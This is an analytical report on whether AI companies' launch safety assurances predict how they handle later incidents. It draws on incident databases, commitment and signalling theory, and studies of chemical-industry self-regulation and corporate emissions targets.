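# Do AI companies' launch assurances predict how they handle later incidents?

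## What is being compared, and what would count as prediction

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine and wrote that it had been "intentional in implementing safeguards to defend against harmful content". Ten days later, it limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty per day, as the news site TechHQ reported in *ChatGPT: Microsoft limiting Bing AI chatbot sessions to five queries*.

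AI companies make statements like Microsoft's at almost every launch of a model or a product built on one. The launch post usually says that staff have tested the system, that safeguards are in place and that monitoring will continue. Some of these systems later fail in public, and the company has to decide what to do. The launch post counts as predictive if someone who has read it can forecast that decision better than someone who has not. A post can be predictive even if it did not oblige the company to act.

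### Terms

A launch assurance is a public statement by a company, made within about a week of a launch, about a product's safety, reliability or future treatment. Most are generic, meaning that no later event could clearly contradict them. For example, Microsoft wrote in its launch post that its work with OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, built on a long effort to make its systems "responsible by design". No failure of the chatbot would prove that statement false, since a responsibly designed product can still fail unexpectedly. A specific assurance names an action, a threshold or a date, so that an outsider can check it. An invented example is "We will publish an account of any withdrawal within thirty days."

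In this report, an incident is a publicly documented failure or harm involving a released AI product. Organisations that collect incidents define them differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm has happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, uses a broader definition. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), it includes any "alleged harm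 or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The broader definition is better for studying how companies behave, because they often act on embarrassment alone. For example, a company may remove features from a chatbot within a fortnight because it berated users, even if nobody was injured.

Incident handling is what the company says and does after an incident, and how fast. The AI Incident Database uses the narrower term "response" for an official public reply from an organisation allegedly responsible. When Richards and her co-authors read the reports that editors had tagged as responses, they found that almost none met that definition. Some recorded the reactions of victims or legislators. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame a supplier or the user. A record used to forecast company conduct should include those evasive remarks, and should also note when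 a company said nothing.

### What a company can do after a failure

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, September 2023) lists the measures a developer could take if a model proved dangerous after release. It sorts restrictions on a model into five groups, from limits on particular users to complete shutdown. The table below keeps those groups and adds the milder steps discussed elsewhere in the paper, along with rollback, which the paper treats as a fallback for customers who cannot do without the service.

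| Response | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Statement | Acknowledges, explains or disputes the failure |
| Notice and review | Alerts customers and looks for the root cause; if it publishes the findings, the result is a post-mortem |
| User-based restriction | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only an approved list |
| Access frequency limit | Caps the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications |
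| Capability or feature restriction | Filters outputs, resets sessions, shortens the text the model can take into account, or trains a capability away |
| Use case restriction | Forbids high-stakes uses, or cuts the model off from outside tools |
| Rollback | Replaces the model or update with an earlier version |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model from the market, powers it off, destroys it, or suspends it until an independent review |

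Companies can combine these restrictions, as Microsoft did with Bing. The cap of fifty turns a day was an access frequency limit, and the cap of five turns per conversation was a session reset. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* justified the reset by saying that long sessions confused the model. A persona restriction limits the character or tone a chatbot may adopt, or who may talk to it in that role, and fits most naturally among the feature restrictions.

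O'Brien and his co-authors were writing advice with catastrophes in mind, and only for models that a developer runs on servers it controls. A company cannot recall a model whose files anyone may download. Actual responses by companies and others are messier. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from 9,705 press articles about AI incidents, found explicit countermeasures in 6,893 of them, and tried to fit those into a scheme MIT researchers had compiled from published guidance. They had to add four categories, including one for corrective and restrictive actions and one for avoidance and denial. About 40% of the labels they assigned (9,629 of 23,994) described patterns the older scheme did not cover. That figure is based on articles, not incidents, and includes the actions of courts and regulators as well as companies, so it does not show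 how often companies deny things, but it is reason enough to include denial in the list of responses.

The choice also depends on the business a company could lose, since shutting down a model can break the applications customers have built on it and send those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer once other firms have built a model into their products. A forecaster therefore has a good deal of evidence about how a company might respond before reading its launch post.

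They also advise companies to set thresholds in advance. For example, if someone demonstrably uses the model to design a dangerous pathogen, the company would limit access to a short list of safety-critical users. Such a rule isn't an assurance if the company keeps it in an internal playbook, but publishing it at launch would give observers an especially useful one, because it specifies both the trigger and the response.

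### Fidelity and prediction

There are two ways to hold a launch assurance against later events, and people often run them together.

Fidelity is whether the company did what it said. Testing it requires a specific assurance, because a generic one cannot fail the test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tests fidelity by scoring 16 companies against eight promises, and reports an average score of 53%.

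An assurance predicts a company's response to an incident if knowing the assurance improves a forecast of that response over the base rate, which is how often the response follows incidents regardless of what the company said at launch. Base rates can be hard to improve on. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found technical changes to the AI system in 112 incidents, or 10.57% of its sample. Forecasting "no technical change" every time, without reading any assurances, would have been right about nine times in ten.

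A company can handle incidents well even when its launch assurances don't predict how it handles them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer collects 20 incidents, 8 after specific assurances and 12 after generic ones, and counts how many the company corrected promptly.

| Assurance at launch (invented data) | Incidents | Prompt corrections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 8 | 6 | 75% |
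| Generic | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| All | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Most of these companies behaved well, and each of them could point to its launch post and say it had behaved as promised. But the posts did not help with forecasting. An observer who knew only the base rate would put the chance of a prompt correction at 75%, and reading the assurance would not change that estimate.

If two of the prompt corrections in this invented example move from the generic group to the specific one, the specific group stands at 8 of 8 and the generic group at 7 of 12, or 58%, with the overall rate unchanged. The assurance is now informative, but only for forecasts that give probabilities. A yes-or-no forecast would still be "prompt correction" for both groups, because that remains the more likely outcome in each. A standard measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast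 probability and what happened (1 for a correction, 0 for none), so lower is better. Forecasting 75% every time scores 0.188. Forecasting 100% after specific assurances and 58% after generic ones scores 0.146, an improvement of about a fifth.

Chance could also produce that pattern. If the five uncorrected incidents had fallen at random among the 20, all five would have landed in the generic group about 5% of the time. So 20 cases are barely enough to detect even a lopsided pattern, and too few to detect a mild one.

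*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and checked whether each company's filings had already named that type of risk when the incident began. They had in 45% of cases. Randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, a thousand times, also gave 45%, so the overall figure is not evidence of foresight. The results differed by type of risk, however. Filings had named the risk for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, compared with 54% expected by chance. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, they had named it for 1%, compared with 29% expected by chance. The filings therefore did carry information, much of it in what they left out. But the comparison tests only whether a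 company's statements anticipated an incident, and a company can foresee a failure and still handle it badly.

### Why the prediction test is hard to run

Nearly all AI companies give safety assurances at launch, which makes it hard to test whether the assurances predict anything. If every company says its product is safe, readers cannot use that statement to tell which companies will act on later incidents, and there are no launches without assurances to compare with.

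Research on cybersecurity shows how a statement can lose its value this way. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, trained a model to classify firms by whether the press later reported a security breach, using only the text of the risk warnings in their annual filings. It was right about 77% of the time. That is much better than guessing if half the firms suffered a breach, but barely better than always answering "no breach" if a quarter did. Warnings that focused on what the firm was doing to reduce the risk were less likely to be followed by a breach. In October 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing such risks. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that the presence of a warning was related to later incidents before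 the guidance, but that the relation became statistically insignificant afterwards. They suggest that the guidance may have led firms to disclose regardless of their actual risk.

AI launch assurances are only loosely comparable to risk factors. A risk factor is a warning, and a misleading one can bring legal liability, while a launch assurance is meant to calm concerns. But the same mechanism applies to both. When every company gives an assurance, the only informative difference is in what exactly each one says, so this report sorts assurances into specific and generic.

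Selection is a harder problem, because outsiders see only the failures that somebody publicised. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. The press, as Richards and colleagues point out, favours what is surprising or controversial, and the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English. This could bias the test in either direction. A company that makes specific promises because it has good monitoring may catch and fix most failures before outsiders notice, so its best conduct never enters the data. But a specific promise also gives reporters something to check, so its breaches may be over-represented.

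Public outcry may also produce a response by itself. Microsoft limited Bing chats days after media outlets had called the chatbot's answers potentially dangerous, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether Microsoft was honouring what it had said about safeguards or reacting to the coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues give two more examples. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to anything the companies had disclosed.

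The obvious remedy is to compare incidents that drew similar amounts of attention, but attention is hard to measure. The number of articles filed under an incident in the AI Incident Database is a poor guide, because a single volunteer may have submitted most of them. Attention also depends partly on the assurance. A product failure is more newsworthy when it breaks a promise, so a specific assurance might predict a fast response simply because breaking it draws more attention. That would still count as prediction, but it would be weak evidence of good faith.

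### The record for each case

Cases become comparable only if each one supplies the same facts. Six are enough.

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Assurance | The company's exact words and their date |
| Incident | What failed, and when the public learned of it |
| Delay | Days from the first public report to the company's response |
| Response | What the company said and which measures it took, including none |
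| New promise | Anything the company undertook to do next |
| Fate of the promise | Kept, broken or impossible to check, with the date |

The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including the harm, the economic setting and the AI model. It serves governments that want to spot risky systems, and Perset and colleagues say that it offers no guidance on corrective action. A test of whether launch assurances predict incident handling needs less detail about the system and more about what the company said.

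Exact wording matters because a paraphrase can easily make a generic assurance specific, for example by turning "we take reports seriously" into "they promised to act on reports". The delay runs from the first public report, since outsiders seldom know when the company found out. If the company issued a statement and changed the product on different days, the record needs both dates, because a company may apologise within hours but change nothing for a month.

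The last two entries are there because companies tend to make new assurances while handling an incident. A company that suspends a feature may say when it will bring the feature back, or what will be different next time. Such promises are easier to check because they are often more specific than anything in the launch post and are made while reporters are paying attention.

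## When a public statement binds the company that makes it

A company that promised at launch to publish a post-mortem of any serious failure may prefer to say nothing when the failure is embarrassing. Whether its promise helps a forecaster depends on what happens to companies that stay silent. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, using house sales, job applications and threats of war as examples, and much of what they found applies to launch posts.

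### Making a promise expensive to break

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to accept $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 has become his real limit. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking one's word heavily enough to change later behaviour.

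A commitment device fails if someone can easily undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A company that publishes a safety policy and reserves the right to amend it has an even weaker device, because it can release itself without paying anyone.

Schelling wrote mostly about threats and bargaining positions, but he thought promises needed the same support. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explained that a company would want this right because people will lend to it or sign a contract with it only if a court can make it pay. A company can also back a promise with its reputation, but this works only if the audience learns both what the company promised and what it did.

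Vague wording makes a promise less binding because people can't check whether it was kept. Schelling gives the example of a government that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Nobody can tell from the export figures whether it tried, since exports depend on many other things. In 1950 the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies. But it had not fixed how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded anyone. A promise to "respond appropriately" to incidents has the same flaw. Schelling proposed tying the promise to something people can observe, such as a date, even if the choice is a little arbitrary.

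### What a free statement can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or effort and break without penalty. It can still be informative, as when a passenger, who has no reason to lie, tells a taxi driver where to go. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled cheap talk between a speaker and a listener whose interests agree only in part. The speaker knows something the listener does not and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener learns more when the two want similar things.

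An example with invented numbers shows why. A product's safety can be anything from 0 to 1, with each level equally likely. Customers want their reliance on the product to equal its safety. The company knows the true safety level and wants reliance to be 0.1 higher. If customers believed exact figures, the company would inflate them, so customers don't believe them. But the company can still credibly tell customers whether safety is above or below 0.3. Customers who hear "below" choose a reliance of 0.15, the middle of that range, and customers who hear "above" choose 0.65. A company whose product has a safety of 0.2 wants a reliance of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If the company wanted reliance to be higher than safety by 0.25 or more, customers couldn't believe even these two messages and would learn nothing from them.

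According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, the speaker can reveal everything when the two sides want exactly the same thing, but the listener gains nothing by listening when their interests are directly opposed.

AI companies and their customers both want to avoid disasters, but a company also wants customers to trust a mediocre product. On this model, the most readers can learn from a launch post is whether the company is willing to call the product safe. Companies rarely launch products they would call unsafe, so readers usually know this from the launch itself.

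The model covers reports of fact, such as "we tested this with outside experts". In a survey of experiments on such models, Blume, Lai and Lim distinguish conveying private information from making promises. "We will keep monitoring" is a promise, and the company may not yet know whether it will keep it. To judge a promise, we need to know what the company has already given up to be believed and what it would lose by breaking the promise.

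### Paying to be believed

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how a cost can convey information. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which are which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers only 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker would be left with 0.5 if he got the education and 1 if he didn't, so he skips it. A stronger worker would be left with 1.25 instead of 1, so he gets it. Employers can then identify the stronger workers by their education. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

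A careless company can put an assurance in a launch post as easily as a careful one can. Inviting outside researchers to attack the product and publish what they find is a better signal of care, because a company with a fragile product has more to lose by doing so.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways national leaders can make themselves believed. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by making a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising does both, since it costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war, and found that leaders may then bluff.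 Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested these two signals and two variants in experiments, and found that all four could make a signaller more credible when the costs were high.

Sinking costs and tying hands affect incident handling differently. Money spent on testing before a launch is a sunk cost. It is evidence that the company cared about safety at the time, but it does not make a rollback any cheaper six months later. A promise to refund customers if a feature stays broken for a week ties the company's hands, because it gives it a new reason to fix the feature.

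### When keeping a promise pays

These ideas can be combined in one condition. A company keeps its word when

C < p × L

C is what the company spends or gives up to keep the promise, minus anything it gains from the promised action. The chance that outsiders notice a breach is p, and L is what the company loses in business, trust and legal penalties if they do. L includes only losses caused by breaking the promise, so it excludes customers who would have left anyway because the product is bad.

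The table applies the condition to a vague promise and one with a specific date. In each case, a noticed breach costs the company $10 million: $6 million in lost trade, $3 million in lost trust and $1 million in penalties.

| Promise (invented numbers) | Net cost of keeping it | Chance a breach is noticed | Expected loss from a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will respond quickly to serious problems" | $2m | 5% | $0.5m | Not kept |
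| "We will publish a post-mortem within 30 days of any withdrawal" | $2m | 60% | $6m | Kept |
| The same dated promise, when the post-mortem would expose an expensive flaw | $8m | 60% | $6m | Not kept |

The first two promises cost the same to keep and differ only in how likely outsiders are to spot a breach. With these costs, the company keeps its word once the chance of detection exceeds 20%.

In the third case, the company can also rewrite the promise before it falls due. Suppose people notice the change half the time, and the company then loses $6 million, less than for a breach because it has technically broken nothing. The expected loss is $3 million, compared with $6 million for an open breach and $8 million for keeping the promise, so the company rewrites it. In the second case, keeping the promise costs only $2 million, so the company has no reason to rewrite it.

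If C is zero or negative, the company would have done what it promised anyway, so keeping the promise doesn't show that the promise bound it. The promise changes the company's behaviour only when C is above zero and below p × L.

### Four predictions

The condition yields four predictions about how AI companies will handle incidents.

1. Generic assurances carry no information about the response. Hardly any event contradicts them, so the chance that someone identifies a breach is close to zero, and any company can issue them for free. If companies that gave one kind of generic assurance reliably responded faster than companies that gave another, this prediction would be wrong.

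2. Companies keep specific promises when keeping them is cheap. They should publish a promised report more reliably than they withdraw a popular product. Repeatedly keeping expensive promises that nobody was checking would count against this prediction.

3. Companies keep promises better when they make them to customers who can leave. Such customers can take their business elsewhere, which raises L, and they often notice failures quickly because they use the product. Someone whose likeness appears in a fake image made by a stranger has no subscription to cancel. A business that has built its own software on a model may find leaving slow and expensive, so a large customer does not necessarily have much leverage.

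4. Companies rewrite costly promises before they break them. Schelling used the word "casuistry" for a negotiator's reinterpretation of an earlier commitment so that a concession does not look like a retreat. A company can do the same by adding a condition, redefining a threshold or replacing one target with another. Safety policies that a company can amend on its own are an obvious place to look. An observer needs dated copies of the text, because the latest version may show no trace of the old promise.

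### The case that reputation is enough

Someone could object that the condition is correct but the invented numbers make L far too small. Leading AI companies launch products several times a year and want people to believe them each time. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values future dealings more than what it could gain by cheating once. Spence limited his model to people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation, and noted that frequent participants might be accurate now so that others will believe them later.

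Suppose trust is worth $3 million to a company at every launch, and the company values each future launch at 90% of the one before. Losing that trust permanently would cost it $27 million. If there is a 60% chance that people notice a breach, the expected loss is $16.2 million, which is enough to make the company keep even the $8 million promise in the table without a court or contract to enforce it.

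A public statement also helps employees and journalists hold the company to its word. Employees know things about an incident that outsiders do not, and they can quote the launch post in a meeting, resign or talk to a reporter. A journalist can compare what the company said with what it did. Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials cannot accept a low offer even if they want to. A chief executive who tells staff and the public that safety comes first may similarly find it harder to back down. Even a generic assurance could then bind the company a little, because readers can judge a company hypocritical without finding a strict contradiction. If that is right, the first prediction is too strong.

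The argument depends on how long people hold a breach against the company. If customers trust it again after two launches, the loss in the example falls from $27 million to about $5.1 million, and the expected loss to about $3.1 million. The company then has no reason to keep a promise that costs $8 million to honor. And if only 5% of breaches become public, even permanent distrust adds just $1.35 million to the expected cost of breaking a vague promise. Employees may make exposure considerably more likely, but they have to agree among themselves that the company has broken its word, which is harder when the wording is vague. Researchers have studied how well reputation works in practice in other industries, with much larger samples than AI offers.

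### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had strong reasons to care about its reputation. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

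The codes specified activities for companies to carry out but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves, nobody outside had to check, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

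In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business.

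Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.40 in annual changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relied entirely on firms that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

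The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But in one model, the annual rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members.

Responsible Care was close to a generic assurance, and its members were on average dirtier than other firms. King and Lenox had expected dirtier firms to join because they had more to gain from the programme's protection. AI companies may behave similarly, with those that expect trouble offering more reassurance. A generic assurance would then be a warning sign. The finding is not certain, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, and because the models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement.

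American nuclear operators had a similar body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier scholar had judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. A federal regulator backed the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from informed outsiders.

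Responsible Care later moved in that direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reported that changes to the programme seemed to have helped and that participants were now more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This fits the condition, since verification makes a breach easier to notice, but other changes over the same years could also explain the improvement.

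### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate emissions targets are a better match for specific assurances, because they name an amount and a year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 firms with targets ending in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and kept those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the firm had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

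| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms with a press release on the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

More than three times as many targets disappeared as openly failed, as the fourth prediction would suggest. When 2020 arrived, for example, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

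Not all the disappearances were evasions, since Jiang and her co-authors found that some firms had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. On average, these firms cut emissions about as much as firms that met their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Of the disappeared targets whose outcomes the researchers could calculate from firms' own figures, 63.2% would have been missed. The pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

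Targets also disappeared more often in countries where the law required environmental disclosure. Going by the study's counts, 34% disappeared there, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when firms are under more pressure to meet a target, letting it disappear may be less harmful to them than missing it. If so, closer scrutiny can lead firms to rewrite more targets as well as meet more of them, at least when nobody keeps track of the old ones.

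The evidence on whether cost matters is mixed. Firms met their targets most often in industries that emit relatively little carbon, such as health care and finance, and least often in energy and materials, where cuts are presumably harder. That supports the second prediction. But firms with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them, which is hard to explain if cost determines whether firms keep their promises. A 61% success rate also doesn't prove that the targets bound anyone, because many firms may have promised cuts they already expected to make.

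Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after firms missed their targets. But announcing the targets years earlier had improved both media sentiment and ratings. The press reported only 3 of the 88 failures. If 3 in 88 was the true chance of exposure, a firm that cared only about the consequences of exposure would meet a target only if exposure would cost it at least 29 times as much as compliance.

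The three exceptions give some support to the case that reputation matters. All three firms had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. The failures at Kraft Heinz and FedEx appeared in headlines. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both firms also faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two share-price movements prove very little, but they suggest that exposure can hurt a firm. Firms that received more press coverage on greenhouse gases also met their targets more often. But journalists relied on the firms' own admissions, so firms risked this exposure by being candid.

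Companies commonly set climate targets despite weak penalties. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Having a target therefore does little to distinguish one large company from another, much like giving a safety assurance at an AI launch.

Neither study tests the third prediction, about customers who can leave. Pollution mostly harms people who are not the polluter's customers, but a chatbot's failures often affect paying users directly, which should make AI companies more responsive than these results suggest. An incident also puts a company in the news just when its promise applies, whereas a missed emissions target appears, if at all, in a long report. So the chance that someone notices a broken promise is probably well above 3% if the promise concerns a prominent failure, but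 perhaps no higher than that if it concerns routine monitoring.

Both studies were possible only because firms had reported comparable figures year after year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies publish no such figures on how they handle incidents, so outsiders have had to assemble the record from news reports.

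## What incident databases show about company responses

Most of that record is in three public databases. Editors and volunteers maintain the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, while the OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles by event. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three, removed duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Other researchers' counts of what companies did after such incidents provide the base rates.

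### Companies comment far more often than they change the product

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao et al.) covers all 1,060 incidents with complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024. The researchers read 200 of them closely to define ten types of response, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to search the incident summaries and linked articles for each type, counting only what the text explicitly stated. The table shows the seven types that companies most often carry out themselves. The last column shows how often the model agreed with human coders on whether a response was present, in 20 test incidents per type.

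| Response | All incidents | Incidents where an AI company did it | Agreement with human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 (51.0%) | 489 (46.1%) | 85% |
| Investigation | 357 (33.7%) | 72 (6.8%) | 80% |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 (11.4%) | 97 (9.2%) | 90% |
| Design change | 112 (10.6%) | 109 (10.3%) | 80% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 (7.5%) | 29 (2.7%) | 95% |
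| Compensation | 65 (6.1%) | 53 (5.0%) | 80% |
| Discontinued product or feature | 47 (4.4%) | 39 (3.7%) | 85% |

Companies made public statements more than four times as often as they changed a design. The category of public statements includes denials and justifications as well as apologies. After a lawsuit over a crash, for example, Tesla released vehicle logs suggesting that the driver was at fault.

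The counts for product removal, redesign and discontinuation add up to 245. Some incidents probably involved more than one of these changes, so companies changed the product in at most 23% of cases. Rollbacks and usage caps have no rows of their own, so a rollback might be counted as a redesign or a removal, depending on how a journalist described it.

These rates are rough. Overall, the model agreed with human coders on the action 87% of the time and on who took it 79% of the time. It was wrong about design changes in 4 of the 20 test incidents, which matters a good deal because design changes are rare. The true rate would be about 6% if four in ten of the design changes it flagged were false alarms, or about 18% if it instead missed four in ten of the real ones.

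The mix of companies also makes it harder to forecast what a chatbot maker will do. Xiao and colleagues define an AI company as any firm that develops, deploys or sells a system that caused harm, so their sample includes a delivery company's pay algorithm and a start-up that monitored workers' emotions. Many firms in the sample never published anything like a launch post for a new model.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a newer count, also suggests that withdrawals are uncommon. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents under a protocol fixed in advance, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. In the AIAAIC data, removals and discontinuations by anyone, including regulators, account for at most 16% of incidents. The two studies define their categories differently, but in both, most harmful systems kept running.

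Perez also identified what was missing when a system could have been stopped but wasn't. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional authority to act. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own, it was mostly the technical means. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers usually has both, so it can usually choose whether to leave the chatbot running.

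### Official accounts are rarer still

Richards and colleagues looked for company responses that went beyond a comment to the press. They downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents. Editors had tagged reports as responses in 48 of these, or 5%. The editors only began tagging responses in 2023, but the rate among incidents added since then was still only 5.8%.

Only five of the 163 reports tagged to the 48 incidents were official accounts that the organisation had volunteered. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but its finding that 97% did not meet the database's definition is consistent only with 163.) The five included Microsoft's post about its chatbot Tay and Google's statement about historical images made by Gemini. According to Richards and colleagues, the organisations said they intended to learn, but did not say what they had learnt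 or what they would do differently.

Five reports among 962 incidents is a far lower rate than the 46% of AIAAIC incidents in which a company made a statement. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because the AIAAIC count includes a spokesperson's reply to a journalist. The method also matters, because Richards and her co-authors examined only reports that editors had tagged and would have missed any official statement the editors overlooked. The 6.8% of AIAAIC incidents that companies investigated is probably a better guide to how often they publish a post-mortem, but only as a rough ceiling, because companies often don't publish their findings. Figma's chief executive, for instance, launched a review of an AI feature suspected of copying designs, but the company never fully disclosed the results.

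Companies say even less in documents that carry legal liability. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents in which the company's SEC filings had named the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of cases the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that risk. It named the technology, product or harm involved in only 2.7%, and reported the incident itself in a further 1.2%. We would expect this pattern if companies commented freely only where they risked little by doing so. A more innocent explanation is that filings have to cover only what matters to investors, and one bad chatbot answer is trivial compared with Alphabet's revenue.

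Richards and her co-authors also saw tentative signs that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its technology harmed users in the Tay case, but it opened an inquiry within a month when its technology harmed another organisation. This fits the prediction that companies treat customers with bargaining power better, although two incidents are very weak evidence.

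### Promises that get counted as actions

Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract company responses from a larger pool of text, drawn from all three databases. Their new category for restrictions has one part for removing a feature or withdrawing a service and another for limits on use, such as pausing a rollout or halting deployment in one country. Their category for denial includes rejecting responsibility, refusing a request to remove content and insisting that the company has followed the law.

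The researchers' label counts can't serve as base rates because they are based on articles rather than incidents, and each article could receive up to five labels. They reviewed 300 classified articles by hand but published no accuracy figure. Rewording the model's instructions changed each label's share by only 1–3%, which suggests that the model was consistent, though it could have repeated the same errors each time.

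The bigger difficulty for studying launch assurances is that some of the "responses" are themselves promises, so a test that uses these labels to see whether companies keep their word would sometimes compare one promise with another. In one of the paper's examples, about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, the model's list of mitigations includes both the removal of more than 50 channels and YouTube's generic assurance that it quickly takes action whenever it discovers inappropriate content. Similarly, a company that promises not to use AI for some task counts as having imposed a restriction.

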